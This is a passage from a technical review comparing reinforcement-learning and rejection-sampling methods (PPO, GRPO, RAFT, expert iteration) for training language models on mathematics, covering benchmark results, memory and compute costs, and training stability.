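Most of the GSM8K differences are small enough that they could easily be noise. The test set has 1,319 problems, so a 2-point gap between two models is about one standard error. Expert iteration leads the best PPO run by 2 points after SFT, and PPO leads by 1 point without SFT. The only gap that is probably real is the 4 points between expert iteration and verifier-only PPO on the 7B model after SFT.

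The SVAMP gap is far too large to be sampling error, but its size depends on how the models are tested. If each model answers 96 times and the most common final answer counts, expert iteration's lead shrinks from 14 points to 5 on the 7B model and from 18 to 9 on the 13B model. The PPO models could often reach the right answer, but their greedy answers were less reliable.

The sampling temperature may be part of the reason. Without SFT, Havrilla and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0 for expert iteration but had to use 0.2 for PPO, because higher values often made training collapse. PPO therefore trained on much less varied solutions. Havrilla and colleagues suggest that changing the temperature during training would probably improve PPO. The low temperature can't be the whole explanation, though, since PPO matched expert iteration on GSM8K without SFT.

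The KL penalty is also unlikely to be the cause. If the starting model solves a problem 5% of the time, moving all the probability onto correct answers gives a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.05)$, or about 3 nats. At β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.15, against a possible reward of 1, so the optimal policy under the penalty would still solve the problem almost every time.

### Why copying correct answers may be enough

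Havrilla and colleagues offer two reasons why a method as simple as expert iteration keeps up with PPO. The first is that writing a solution is deterministic. In a game with dice, a player can win after a bad move, and a learner that copies every winning game will copy the bad move too. PPO copes better with this because its critic learns the average outcome. In text generation, by contrast, each new state is the old text plus the chosen token, so repeating a correct solution token by token always gives the correct answer again.

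This argument is sound, but it applies equally to chat, where Havrilla and colleagues think PPO does better. Determinism can explain why imitation works for language models in general, but not why imitation would work better on mathematics than on human preferences.

Their second reason is that neither method explores much. PPO's usual advantage in games comes from discovering strategies that the untrained network would almost never try. In the Llama-2 runs, both methods improved quickly and then stopped improving. Learned guidance helped PPO slightly after SFT and made almost no difference to expert iteration. A denser reward, which compared each intermediate step with a reference solution, slightly lowered PPO's accuracy, perhaps because it tied the model to one way of solving each problem. With 96 attempts per problem, most trained models solved about the same share of the test set. Havrilla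 and colleagues conclude that training mostly taught the models to produce solutions they could already find.

If that is right, the two methods select from nearly the same pool of solutions, so a better algorithm has little room to improve the results. The conclusion may not hold for longer training on harder problems. GSM8K requires only grade-school arithmetic, and GPT-4 had already scored 91% on it, according to the paper's table.

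The team also tried making PPO more like rejection sampling by training only on the highest-reward solutions from each sampled group. Most versions did worse than ordinary PPO, and the best setting kept all four sampled solutions, so it filtered nothing. Filtering seems to add little when PPO's advantages already separate good answers from bad ones.

### Unequal starting points

The comparison after SFT was also uneven because PPO continued from the SFT model, whereas expert iteration used that model only to write the first solutions and then started training from the pretrained model. Havrilla and colleagues found this restart crucial for the best results.

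The restart matters because the SFT model had already trained for four epochs on a small, fixed set of solutions. PPO raised that model by only 3 points, from 41% to 44%. It raised a second 7B model, trained for only two epochs, by 7 points, from 36% to 43%. The longer SFT had therefore reduced how much PPO could improve the model. But PPO on the two-epoch model still finished 5 points behind expert iteration, so overfitting before PPO doesn't explain the whole gap.

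PPO also trained with LoRA, but this didn't seem to hurt its accuracy, so LoRA is a less likely explanation than the starting point. The experiment didn't compare the two methods when both continued from the same model, updated the same weights and sampled at the same temperature, which would have been the most informative comparison.

### RAFT, PPO and GRPO on the same schedule

Xiong and colleagues came closer to that in 2025. Their RAFT sampled new answers as often as GRPO did, and they tuned the batch size, mini-batch size and learning rate of every method. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised for mathematics, and LLaMA-3.2-3B, a general instruction-following model, on problems from Numina-Math. That collection holds about 860,000 problems, from Chinese school exercises to international olympiad questions.

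Each model was tested on three benchmarks, with accuracy averaged over 16 answers per problem. The popular AIME 2024 test was left out because its 30 problems gave very noisy results. "Reinforce" here means a policy gradient method that keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping but uses the reward of +1 or −1 directly as the advantage.

| Method | Qwen, Math500 | Qwen, Minerva Math | Qwen, Olympiad Bench | Qwen, average | LLaMA, average |
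|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.3 | 11.0 | 18.6 | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 77.4 | 40.8 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 79.0 | 39.3 | 39.1 | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 80.1 | 40.7 | 40.9 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 80.2 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| GRPO | 81.3 | 45.5 | 42.2 | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 81.9 | 44.2 | 43.1 | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain RAFT and PPO score almost the same on Qwen, and PPO leads by 1 point on LLaMA. RAFT++ beats PPO on both models. GRPO beats RAFT++ by 0.2 points overall on Qwen, though RAFT++ does better on the olympiad problems. On LLaMA, GRPO leads RAFT++ by 0.8 points overall and is ahead on all three tests. The table gives one figure per method and doesn't show how much scores vary across repeated training runs, so a gap of less than a point isn't a good reason to choose one method over another.

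The choice of variant matters more here than the choice between rejection sampling and policy gradients. On Qwen, adding the importance ratio and clipping to RAFT, which makes it RAFT++, gained 3.8 points, and GRPO beat PPO by the same margin. Comparing RAFT with GRPO therefore clearly favours policy gradients, while comparing RAFT++ with PPO clearly favours rejection sampling.

Every method in the table raised Qwen's average by more than 28 points, which is much larger than the differences between the methods. Such large gains from such different updates fit Havrilla and colleagues' view that training mostly brings out what the model can already do. The gains may also reflect the choice of model, because Qwen's developers haven't disclosed the synthetic mathematics data in its pretraining.

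The ranking also depends on the length of the run. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO for about the first 100 rounds, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues link the slowdown to a rapid fall in entropy. RAFT++ might therefore be a reasonable choice for a short run, but there is some reason to prefer GRPO for a long one.

The comparison also says little about the KL penalty, since the PPO that RAFT matched may have run without one.

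### Prompts with no correct answer

GRPO scored 2.4 points higher than plain Reinforce on Qwen and 4.2 points higher on LLaMA, although the two algorithms are similar. To find out why, Xiong and colleagues changed Reinforce one piece at a time on LLaMA-3.2-3B. They attribute the gap to the fact that GRPO ignores prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong.

If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, there is a 66% chance that four samples are all wrong. Reinforce then gives each a reward of −1, which makes all four less likely. Much of the probability they lose goes to other wrong answers, because the batch contains no correct answer to make more likely. GRPO and RAFT both ignore prompts whose samples are all wrong.

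The derivation of the baseline showed that the expected gradient of Reinforce is still correct, so any harm from these prompts must come from noise in small samples or from taking several steps on the same batch. Xiong and colleagues suggest that such prompts produce high-variance, misleading gradients. They also point out that a wrong final answer is a crude signal. A solution with nine good steps and one mistake gets −1 for every token, including the tokens in the good steps.

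They tested the following changes to Reinforce and judged them mainly by the reward during training:

| Change to Reinforce | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove prompts with all answers wrong | Largest gain in reward |
| Remove prompts with all answers correct | Little help |
| Remove both | Slightly higher reward than removing only the all-wrong prompts, and steadier entropy |
| Remove both and divide by the standard deviation | Little further gain |
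| Subtract the prompt's average reward | No gain in reward, and a larger KL from the starting model |

The last row doesn't fit the explanation very well. Subtracting the average gives every answer to an all-wrong prompt an advantage of zero, just as GRPO does. If those prompts were the whole problem, this change should have helped about as much as removing them. But subtracting the average also changes the weights on prompts with mixed results, which may have offset the benefit. When one answer in four is correct, for example, the correct one gets 1.5 and each wrong one −0.5, instead of 1 and −1. The experiment gives good evidence that Reinforce does better without all-wrong prompts, and weaker evidence that those prompts explain GRPO's entire lead.

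Xiong and colleagues' Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds of prompt. It had the highest average on both models, but led GRPO by only 0.1 points on each. It beat plain Reinforce by 4.3 points on LLaMA and 2.5 on Qwen. The larger gain on LLaMA makes sense if all-wrong prompts harm training, because a weaker model fails all four attempts more often. Xiong and colleagues also report that Reinforce-Rej moves less far from the starting model for the accuracy it gains.

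This helps to explain how RAFT can compete without learning from wrong answers. On LLaMA, RAFT beat Reinforce by 1.7 points, so the wrong answers that Reinforce used did more harm than good. On Qwen, Reinforce beat RAFT by 1.6 points. GRPO and RAFT++ both beat plain RAFT on both models, although RAFT++ uses no wrong answers. The ablation didn't include PPO, whose critic should offer some protection, because the advantages on a hard prompt are close to zero if the critic correctly predicts failure.

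### RAFT collapsed on a very small model

Carrino and colleagues judged RAFT much less favourably in 2026. They trained three small instruction-following models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight answers per problem, and compared RAFT with GRPO and "positive-only" GRPO, which keeps the KL penalty but sets every negative advantage to zero. They didn't run PPO itself. The figures are average accuracies over five English mathematics tests.

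| Method | Qwen2.5, 0.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 17.2 | 32.8 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 19.0 | 36.0 |
| Positive-only GRPO | 17.0 | 19.8 | 35.7 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 20.1 | 37.3 |

(The paper prints 13.4 as the Llama model's average before training, but its five scores average 17.2.)

On the two larger models, RAFT improved on the starting point and finished about 1 point behind GRPO. On the 1.5B model, the gap is probably wider than the five-test average, because that average includes AMC23, where RAFT got 25% and GRPO 20%. AMC23 has only 40 problems, so RAFT's lead there is two problems. On the other four tests, GRPO leads by an average of 2.9 points.

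On the smallest model, RAFT more than halved the average accuracy. Reward and answer length collapsed within the first 20 steps, and the model ended up writing very short, useless answers. Positive-only GRPO also collapsed, despite its KL penalty. Carrino and colleagues conclude that negative feedback is indispensable.

That claim is stronger than their results support, because RAFT improved two of the three models. The reward may also have contributed to the collapse. A correct answer earned 1 point, and an answer in the required format earned 0.1 even if it was wrong. Carrino and colleagues describe RAFT as keeping the highest-ranked answer to every prompt, so if all eight answers are wrong, it can keep a wrong answer in the right format. A model with 0.5 billion parameters fails many problems, so its training data could fill up with such answers, and a very short answer can easily meet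 the format.

Positive-only GRPO has the same weakness. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and four have the right format. The rewards are 0.1 and 0, with an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so each well-formatted wrong answer gets an advantage of 1, the same as a correct answer would get in a group where half the answers were correct. Full GRPO has this problem too, but whenever a group contains a correct answer, it can also bring the probability of the well-formatted wrong ones back down, which RAFT and positive-only GRPO never do.

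Xiong and colleagues' RAFT drops every wrong answer, so it avoids this problem. A fairer test on the 0.5B model would filter answers by correctness alone. If RAFT still collapsed, the case for negative feedback would be much stronger.

### PPO's large win on a 150M model

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models so that they would know exactly what data each was trained on. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters, and the data was a mixture of mathematical documents and worked problems. They then trained the models on GSM8K with PPO, GRPO or expert iteration, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

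Zhao and colleagues report that expert iteration consistently did worse than PPO in their setup. In their clearest example, they pretrained a 150M model on data that included eight copies of TinyGSM, a synthetic set of word problems with solutions written as Python programs. PPO brought this model to 60% on the GSM8K test, while three rounds of expert iteration left it below 45%. On 1B models, they found that two rounds of expert iteration brought only marginal gains.

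Expert iteration drew 192 answers per problem (64 in each of three rounds), while PPO drew 80 (8 in each of ten passes over the data), so too few samples can't be the reason. A poor learning rate is also an unlikely reason, since the team tried several for the first round of expert iteration and none gained more than 1 or 2 points.

Zhao and colleagues suspect that expert iteration did worse than PPO because each round fine-tuned the original base model again, whereas PPO kept improving the current one. But Havrilla and colleagues also restarted from the base model, and found that it helped. Restarting may do little harm when a capable base model can learn nearly everything it needs from one filtered dataset, but a lot when a weak one needs many small improvements that build on each other.

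Model size could have this effect. Llama-2 7B is almost 50 times as large as the 150M model, and it gained little more after a few rounds. The marginal gains on the 1B models suggest that a moderate increase in size isn't enough, although two rounds is a short test.

Another explanation, at least as plausible, is that PPO sampled from an updated policy far more often. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, and PPO used 64 at a time, so ten passes gave it more than 1,000 fresh batches. Expert iteration sampled from a new policy only three times. Xiong and colleagues' RAFT took fresh samples in every one of more than 100 rounds without restarting, and it performed about as well as PPO on Qwen. Together, the two results suggest that rejection-sampling methods can match PPO with many short rounds but do worse with a few long ones, though the models and tasks are so different that this remains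 a guess. Running Zhao and colleagues' expert iteration with small batches and no restart would test it directly.

When the pretraining data contained worked problems in several formats, PPO made the model settle on one of them for its answers, usually within the first pass over the data. Accuracy rose most as this happened. Expert iteration shifted the model only slightly towards one format, so part of PPO's advantage may come from settling quickly on a format that works. This can't explain the 15-point gap on the TinyGSM model, however, because TinyGSM was the only set of worked problems in its pretraining data.

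Converging quickly on one format sometimes hurt accuracy. In one mixture, the 150M model converged on a format that had been less accurate than TinyGSM's at the start. Its final accuracy was lower than that of a similar model that converged on TinyGSM's format, and its accuracy also fell near the end of training.

In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty made little difference to PPO's accuracy. Runs with β = 0 and β = 0.001 did about equally well, and a run with β = 0.01 reached a similar single-answer accuracy. But Havrilla and colleagues needed β = 0.05 to keep PPO from collapsing after about a hundred updates. They attributed the collapse to the unusual mix of broken prose and marked-up calculations in GSM8K solutions. The pretraining data for Zhao and colleagues' models included the answer formats they used, which may be why they didn't need the penalty.

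In the same experiments, PPO did better than GRPO, whereas on Qwen GRPO beat PPO by almost 4 points. GRPO was less stable on these small models and often collapsed briefly before recovering. PPO used a critic in both cases, so having a critic doesn't determine which method does better.

### Fine-tuning on answers from a GRPO-trained model

Two further papers claim that supervised fine-tuning can match or beat reinforcement learning. Neither tests a rejection-sampling loop, because some or all of the training answers in each paper came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

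Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on the *DAPO* problems. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B on one correct answer per problem from the GRPO-trained model. The fine-tuned copy averaged 51.3% on five mathematics tests, compared with 50.9% for the GRPO-trained model and 42.7% for the original model.

Outside mathematics, the copy did worse than the GRPO-trained model until it had more data. GRPO had sampled eight answers per problem, so Hou and colleagues enlarged the fine-tuning set in stages. Fine-tuning on about 39,000 correct answers, as many as GRPO had produced during training, closed most of the gap on general reasoning, and adding about 98,000 wrong answers closed the rest. Fine-tuning on a set of the same total size, with 90% of the answers from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B,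 gave better results than GRPO.

Rejection sampling discards wrong answers, but Hou and colleagues suggest that training on them helps because many wrong solutions contain correct steps. They also found that larger training sets covered more of the rarer solution methods, and that models trained on these sets used those methods more often in other subjects.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the untrained model scored 9.2%, the GRPO-trained model 45.7%, and the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's answers 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the fine-tuned model probably often failed to give its answer in a form the grader could read. Some of the GRPO-trained model's apparent improvement in reasoning may therefore be better formatting.

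Ordinary fine-tuning on a GRPO-trained model's correct answers can pass on what that model learned about mathematics, even with one answer per problem. The fine-tuning loss therefore doesn't hold back a rejection-sampling loop; the harder part is producing such answers without a GRPO-trained model. The results also favour keeping several correct answers per problem, at least for performance outside mathematics.

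Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, studied two decision-making tasks. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the model pushes boxes onto targets over many moves and can't undo a bad push. General Points is a card game in which it combines four numbers to make 24. For training data, they sampled 16 answers per problem from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same task, and discarded the wrong ones.

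Lin and colleagues report that this data, combined with varied instructions, let fine-tuning match or surpass GRPO on both tasks. They attribute earlier failures to instructions that never changed during training. A Sokoban model that had learned to answer "up" or "left" kept using those words when a new prompt asked for numbers. To confirm this, they ran a test that asked for numbers but gave credit for the old words, and the model succeeded about as often as on the original task. Replacing the action names with random words during training largely fixed the problem.

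The failing models had learned from bare answers that a search program found, not from their own text. Iterated fine-tuning trains a model on answers it wrote itself, which might preserve more of its ability to follow instructions. But using one prompt template for every round could cause the same problem, and varying the template is an easy precaution.

### The comparisons side by side

The last two rows of the table don't test iterated fine-tuning. Accuracies are percentages, and where two numbers appear, the first is for the method that fine-tunes on selected answers.

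| Study | Model | Task | How often the loop resampled | Policy-gradient method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama-2 7B and 13B, after SFT | GSM8K | 2 rounds, restarting from the pretrained model | PPO with critic, LoRA and β = 0.05 | 48 against 46; 53 against 51 |
| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama-2 7B and 13B, no SFT | GSM8K | 4 or 5 rounds, restarting | Same PPO at a lower sampling temperature | 31 against 32; 40 against 41 |
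| Havrilla and colleagues | Llama-2 7B and 13B, no SFT | SVAMP | Up to 5 rounds, restarting | Same PPO at a lower sampling temperature | 58 against 44; 69 against 51 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Three mathematics tests | Every 1,024 prompts, continuing | PPO with critic | RAFT 52.3 and RAFT++ 56.1 against PPO 52.5 |
| Xiong and colleagues | LLaMA-3.2-3B | Three mathematics tests | Every 1,024 prompts, continuing | Same PPO | RAFT 25.9 and RAFT++ 27.6 against PPO 26.9 |
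| Zhao and colleagues | 150M, pretrained from scratch | GSM8K | 3 rounds, restarting | PPO with critic and β = 0.001 | Below 45 against 60 |
| Carrino and colleagues | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Five mathematics tests | Small batches | GRPO with KL penalty, no PPO run | 8.7 against 25.6 |
| Carrino and colleagues | Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B | Five mathematics tests | Small batches | GRPO with KL penalty, no PPO run | 19.0 against 20.1; 36.0 against 37.3 |
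| Hou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Five mathematics tests | No loop; one correct answer per problem from a GRPO-trained model | GRPO | 51.3 against 50.9 |
| Lin and colleagues | Several language models | Sokoban and General Points | No loop; answers from an RL-trained model | GRPO | Fine-tuning matched or surpassed GRPO |

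## How much sampling, memory and tuning does each method need?

A training method can use little of one resource but a lot of another. Researchers variously count the rollouts a method generates, the answers it trains on, its gradient steps, its memory use and its running time. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) explains that gradient steps measure learning progress, generated tokens measure the work of producing rollouts, which is usually the most demanding part of training, and wall-clock time covers the whole run.

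The measures can give different results even in a carefully matched experiment. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on a synthetic counting problem with an integer answer, giving GRPO and a rejection-sampling method 19,200 rollouts each on the same 100 prompts. The rejection-sampling method drew 192 answers per prompt from the base model at the start, kept the correct ones and fine-tuned on them for several epochs. GRPO drew 64 new answers at each of 300 steps.

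| | Rollouts generated | Answers trained on | Tokens trained on | Gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling, easy prompts | 19,200 | 13,834 | 47.2 million | 6,920 |
| GRPO, easy prompts | 19,200 | 19,200 | 12.4 million | 300 |
| Rejection sampling, mixed prompts | 19,200 | 7,961 | 15.9 million | 1,992 |
| GRPO, mixed prompts | 19,200 | 19,200 | 23.0 million | 300 |

On easy prompts, rejection sampling trained on fewer answers than GRPO but almost four times as many tokens, because it trained on the same answers repeatedly. On mixed prompts, it trained on fewer tokens than GRPO but took more than six times as many gradient steps.

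With these rollouts, GRPO finished 8 to 9 points ahead on the test problems, but the rejection-sampling method drew all its answers from the untrained model. On a subset of the mixed prompts, where GRPO led by 10.9 points, Chaudhry also tried three rounds of rejection sampling with fresh samples, which recovered 3.2 points. GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, so many more rounds of rejection sampling might recover more. In Xiong and colleagues' mathematics experiments, RAFT++ and GRPO both drew 4,096 new answers per round, and RAFT++ stayed ahead for about the first 100 rounds, or 410,000 rollouts.

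### Rollouts generated and rollouts kept

Havrilla and colleagues found that, starting from an SFT model on GSM8K, PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000 rollouts, while expert iteration used roughly ten times as many. Both took about a day. PPO's memory needs required smaller mini-batches and slowed its sampling. Expert iteration may have been less than ten times as fast per rollout, however, because PPO's best checkpoint came early in its run. With the published settings, all 4,000 of PPO's gradient steps would use about 256,000 rollouts. If the day covers that whole run, expert iteration was only two or three times as fast per rollout.

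Much of expert iteration's sampling was probably unnecessary. When Havrilla and colleagues started from a pretrained model and cut the number of samples per question from 96 to 4, expert iteration needed more rounds but far fewer rollouts in total, and lost only a few points of accuracy. They report that it then used about as many samples as PPO. The match must be rough, because PPO peaked after about 30,000 rollouts in this setting, and expert iteration uses 30,000 in a single pass over the 7,500 training problems with four samples each.

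RAFT discards an even larger share of its rollouts. With 32 samples for each of 2,048 prompts, it generates 65,536 answers per round and trains on one in 32. The totals below are based on the number of rounds that Dong and colleagues report for each setting.

| Samples per prompt | Rounds | Rollouts generated | Answers kept | Hours on eight A40 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15–18 | 246,000–295,000 | 31,000–37,000 | 5 |
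| 16 | 10–12 | 328,000–393,000 | 20,000–25,000 | 6.05 |
| 32 | 10–12 | 655,000–786,000 | 20,000–25,000 | 7.05 |

The run with 32 samples generated about 2.7 times as many rollouts as the run with 8, but took only 41% longer. Rejected answers have to be generated and scored but are not used for training, and the larger run also needed fewer rounds.

Gulcehre and colleagues say that ReST saves computation compared with PPO by reusing each large dataset, but they compare the number of distinct samples, not GPU time. The better-scoring version of ReST, with two Grow steps, generated a third more samples than PPO, and each Improve step was a long training run. ReST saves the most when generating text takes a lot of computation compared with fine-tuning on it.

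### Memory and hours

Most of PPO's extra memory goes to the critic, because a network in training takes far more memory than a frozen one. In a common setup with the Adam optimiser, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for a full-precision copy of the weight and the optimiser's two running averages. A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes. The totals below are for networks of 7 billion parameters each and exclude the memory for generating text and for intermediate results.

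| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model and KL penalty | 224 GB | 28 GB | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model and KL penalty | 112 GB | 28 GB | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | 112 GB | none | 112 GB |
| RAFT, during fine-tuning | 112 GB | none | 112 GB |

Dropping the critic saves 44% in this example. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives a similar figure of close to half of a run's memory. RAFT can unload the policy before it loads the reward model, so it never needs more memory than ordinary fine-tuning, but switching models takes time. An optional KL penalty also requires running every sampled answer through both the current and the reference model.

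Dong and colleagues' fastest PPO run took about 8.7 hours, even though it trained with LoRA, while RAFT took 5 to 7.05 hours on the same eight GPUs. But this was a single 2023 implementation, and the fastest PPO run used β = 0.01, a weaker penalty than in either of the PPO runs that human judges compared with RAFT.

Dong and colleagues also expected the gap to grow. They argued that RAFT could adopt faster ways of generating text, while PPO might not benefit because it needs gradient records from the forward pass. Later practice has undercut this argument, since a trainer can generate rollouts with a separate, fast inference program and then recompute the token probabilities for the gradient. Chaudhry did this in GRPO runs with vLLM, a widely used inference program, loading the newest weights at every step.

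Generation now takes most of the time in many runs. In a timing test reported in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026), generating programming solutions took 2.70 of GRPO's 3.44 training hours. This limits how much time RAFT can save by not training on wrong answers. If half the answers were wrong and skipping them halved the other 0.74 hours, training would be only about 11% shorter.

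### Hard prompts

A correctness filter learns nothing from a prompt unless at least one answer is right. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance of at least one correct answer in $K$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

For a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, this gives the following.

| Samples | Chance of at least one correct answer | Average number of correct answers |
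|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.078 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.149 | 0.16 |
| 32 | 0.476 | 0.64 |
| 96 | 0.856 | 1.92 |

With four samples, the filter discards everything drawn for this problem in 92% of rounds. With 96 samples, the chance of finding at least one correct answer is 0.856, but each correct answer still takes 50 rollouts on average. Spreading the 96 samples over 24 rounds of four gives the same chance if the policy doesn't change, and a higher one if training on other problems improves the policy in the meantime. Small samples are therefore reasonable when the loop returns to each prompt many times, but a single visit with four samples will probably find no correct answer to a hard problem. GRPO has the same difficulty, because prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong give it no reward signal to learn from.

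Chaudhry's rejection-sampling method drew 192 samples per prompt, but its training set was still uneven. It found no correct answer for five of the 100 mixed prompts. The 34 hard prompts, which the base model had solved at most once in eight attempts, supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept answers (7%). GRPO improved mostly on hard test problems, where training on the mixed prompts raised accuracy from the base model's 29% to 58%. No single-round rejection-sampling run scored above 30% on those problems.

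*DAPO* handles this problem by sampling until it has enough prompts with both right and wrong answers. For problems with a 2% success rate and groups of four, it would generate about 13 groups for each usable one. For programming problems, Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *ReST-RL*, instead sample a set of solutions, take the best one for each suitable prompt, and use its opening lines as a new starting point for GRPO. If the policy succeeds 30% of the time from such a starting point, the chance that four attempts include a correct one rises from 0.078 to 0.76. The method still needs at least one good solution, so it can't help with problems that the policy never solves.

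### What PPO needs to stay stable

Havrilla and colleagues had to adjust many settings to keep PPO from failing, including the KL coefficient, which prevented collapse at 0.05. To save memory, they had the policy and critic share most of one network, but the critic's gradients then interfered with the policy's. They therefore gave the critic a separate branch of four transformer layers and stopped its gradients from reaching the shared part. They also found that a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ helped. They had to match the sampling temperature to the starting model, using 0.7 for an SFT model and 0.2 for a pretrained one.

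A comparison may also understate what PPO can do if it leaves $\lambda$ at a poor default. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics with $\lambda$ at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but came close to GRPO with $\lambda$ at 1. Ahmadian and colleagues had also found 1 to be the best value on human-preference data.

PPO is typically more stable when rewards start near zero, so Dong and colleagues subtracted a constant from them (4.82 for their 3-billion-parameter reward model). RAFT doesn't need this step because it uses rewards only to rank answers.

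### What the loops need

RAFT was much less sensitive to its settings. Dong and colleagues varied the number of samples from 8 to 32, the temperature from 0.7 to 1 and the optional KL coefficient from 0 to 0.1. The average reward started at 0.77 and ended between 2.03 and 2.33 in every run they report. They warn that a higher temperature could produce strange symbols and make training unstable, and they advise inspecting the first filtered dataset and choosing the highest temperature that still gives sensible text. These results cover one model and one reward model, and RAFT collapsed on Carrino and colleagues' 0.5-billion-parameter model, so the method isn't always stable.

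ReST also requires the developer to choose the thresholds and decide when to stop. Gulcehre and colleagues found that the best number of Improve steps depended on the dataset. Reward was not a reliable guide to when to stop, because a second Grow step raised it further but a single Grow step gave the best human ratings. Stopping is easier with a verifier, because the developer can track accuracy on held-out problems, as Havrilla and colleagues did.

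Rejection sampling can also require a search over ordinary fine-tuning settings. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and number of epochs for each of three prompt sets, 27 runs in all. The best learning rate differed by a factor of five between two of the sets, and even the best runs gave no clear improvement over the base model with greedy decoding. For GRPO, Chaudhry used a single recipe from an earlier paper on the same task. The earlier researchers may have done some tuning, so this doesn't show that GRPO needs none, but rejection sampling needed more than its reputation suggests.

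### When is a critic worth its cost?

GRPO has no critic, so it uses less memory and avoids much of the tuning a critic needs. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) compares GRPO with PPO to find out what is lost by dropping the critic, using more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them on language models. Both methods used the same objective, with no KL penalty, and differed mainly in how they calculated advantages.

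PPO generally did better when each update used few rollouts, and GRPO caught up as the batches grew. Wei and colleagues explain this through the direction of the gradient. Let $c$ measure how well a method's average gradient lines up with the true one, with 1 meaning perfect agreement, and let $\nu$ measure its noise. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected agreement is roughly

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

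A critic lowers the noise, but its errors can also lower $c$. Suppose PPO has $c = 0.7$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$, while GRPO has $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 4{,}000$. With 100 rollouts per batch, PPO's agreement is 0.21 and GRPO's is 0.15. With 4,000 rollouts, PPO's is 0.63 and GRPO's is 0.67, because larger batches average out noise but can't correct a critic's systematic errors.

On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, GRPO needed 256 rollouts per batch to match the PPO version that relied least on its critic, and about 1,000 to outperform the version that relied most on its critic. On computer-terminal tasks of up to 64 turns, GRPO matched PPO only at about 2,000 rollouts per batch, the largest size tested, and those runs used one random seed. Once the methods performed equally well, GRPO needed less computation. The critics in the mathematics runs had an unusual advantage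 because the team trained them beforehand and let them see the correct answer and a worked solution.

These results suggest that a critic is most useful for small batches and long tasks. In ordinary mathematics training with hundreds of rollouts per update, GRPO loses little by omitting the critic. RAFT's large memory advantage over PPO in 2023 therefore mostly disappears when RAFT is compared with GRPO using a verifier.

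### Sampling without waiting

Synchronous training, the usual schedule, wastes time because answers differ in length. *DORA* (2026) explains that the next step can't begin until every rollout in the current one is complete, so a few long answers delay the whole batch. Loops with long rounds lose much less time because they wait less often. An expert-iteration run with five rounds waits for its slowest answers five times, while a GRPO run with 300 steps waits 300 times.

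Asynchronous systems avoid the wait by generating new rollouts while the policy trains on earlier ones. An answer may then have been generated by a policy that is a few updates old. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes two ways of limiting this lag. AReaL and StaleFlow cap the number of updates between generation and training, while PipelineRL loads new weights into the generator partway through an answer.

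Asynchronous training can save a lot of time. In a test of the *MOLT* (2026) training system on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 12,000 updates took 68.55 hours with asynchronous training and 164.77 hours with synchronous training. Halfway through, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was almost the same, at 48.80% and 48.91%. PPO can benefit too, and *Relax* (2026) credits AReaL's version of it with speed-ups of up to 2.77 times.

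However, old rollouts can make training less stable. *GAC* (2026) found asynchronous training substantially more prone to collapse than synchronous training. *ThunderSync* (Kang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) avoids old rollouts by computing gradients as answers arrive, and still produces the same updates as synchronous training. It reached the same performance as synchronous training up to 1.9 times faster. With a fixed budget of 128 GPU-hours, it also beat asynchronous training by up to 2.47 percentage points on a software-repair benchmark.

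*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) went further and removed both the critic and the group. It draws one answer per prompt and uses the batch's average reward as the baseline. Training stayed stable for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rollouts up to four updates old. On another 1.5-billion-parameter model, the method scored 38.0% on average, compared with 36.3% for published synchronous results, and used half as many rollouts. But replacing individual parts of the method with common alternatives made training worse or caused it to collapse. Removing the critic and the wait for fresh rollouts has greatly reduced the resources policy-gradient training needs, but it can still fail because of small design choices.

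## Why do outputs become less varied, and does PPO preserve more variety?

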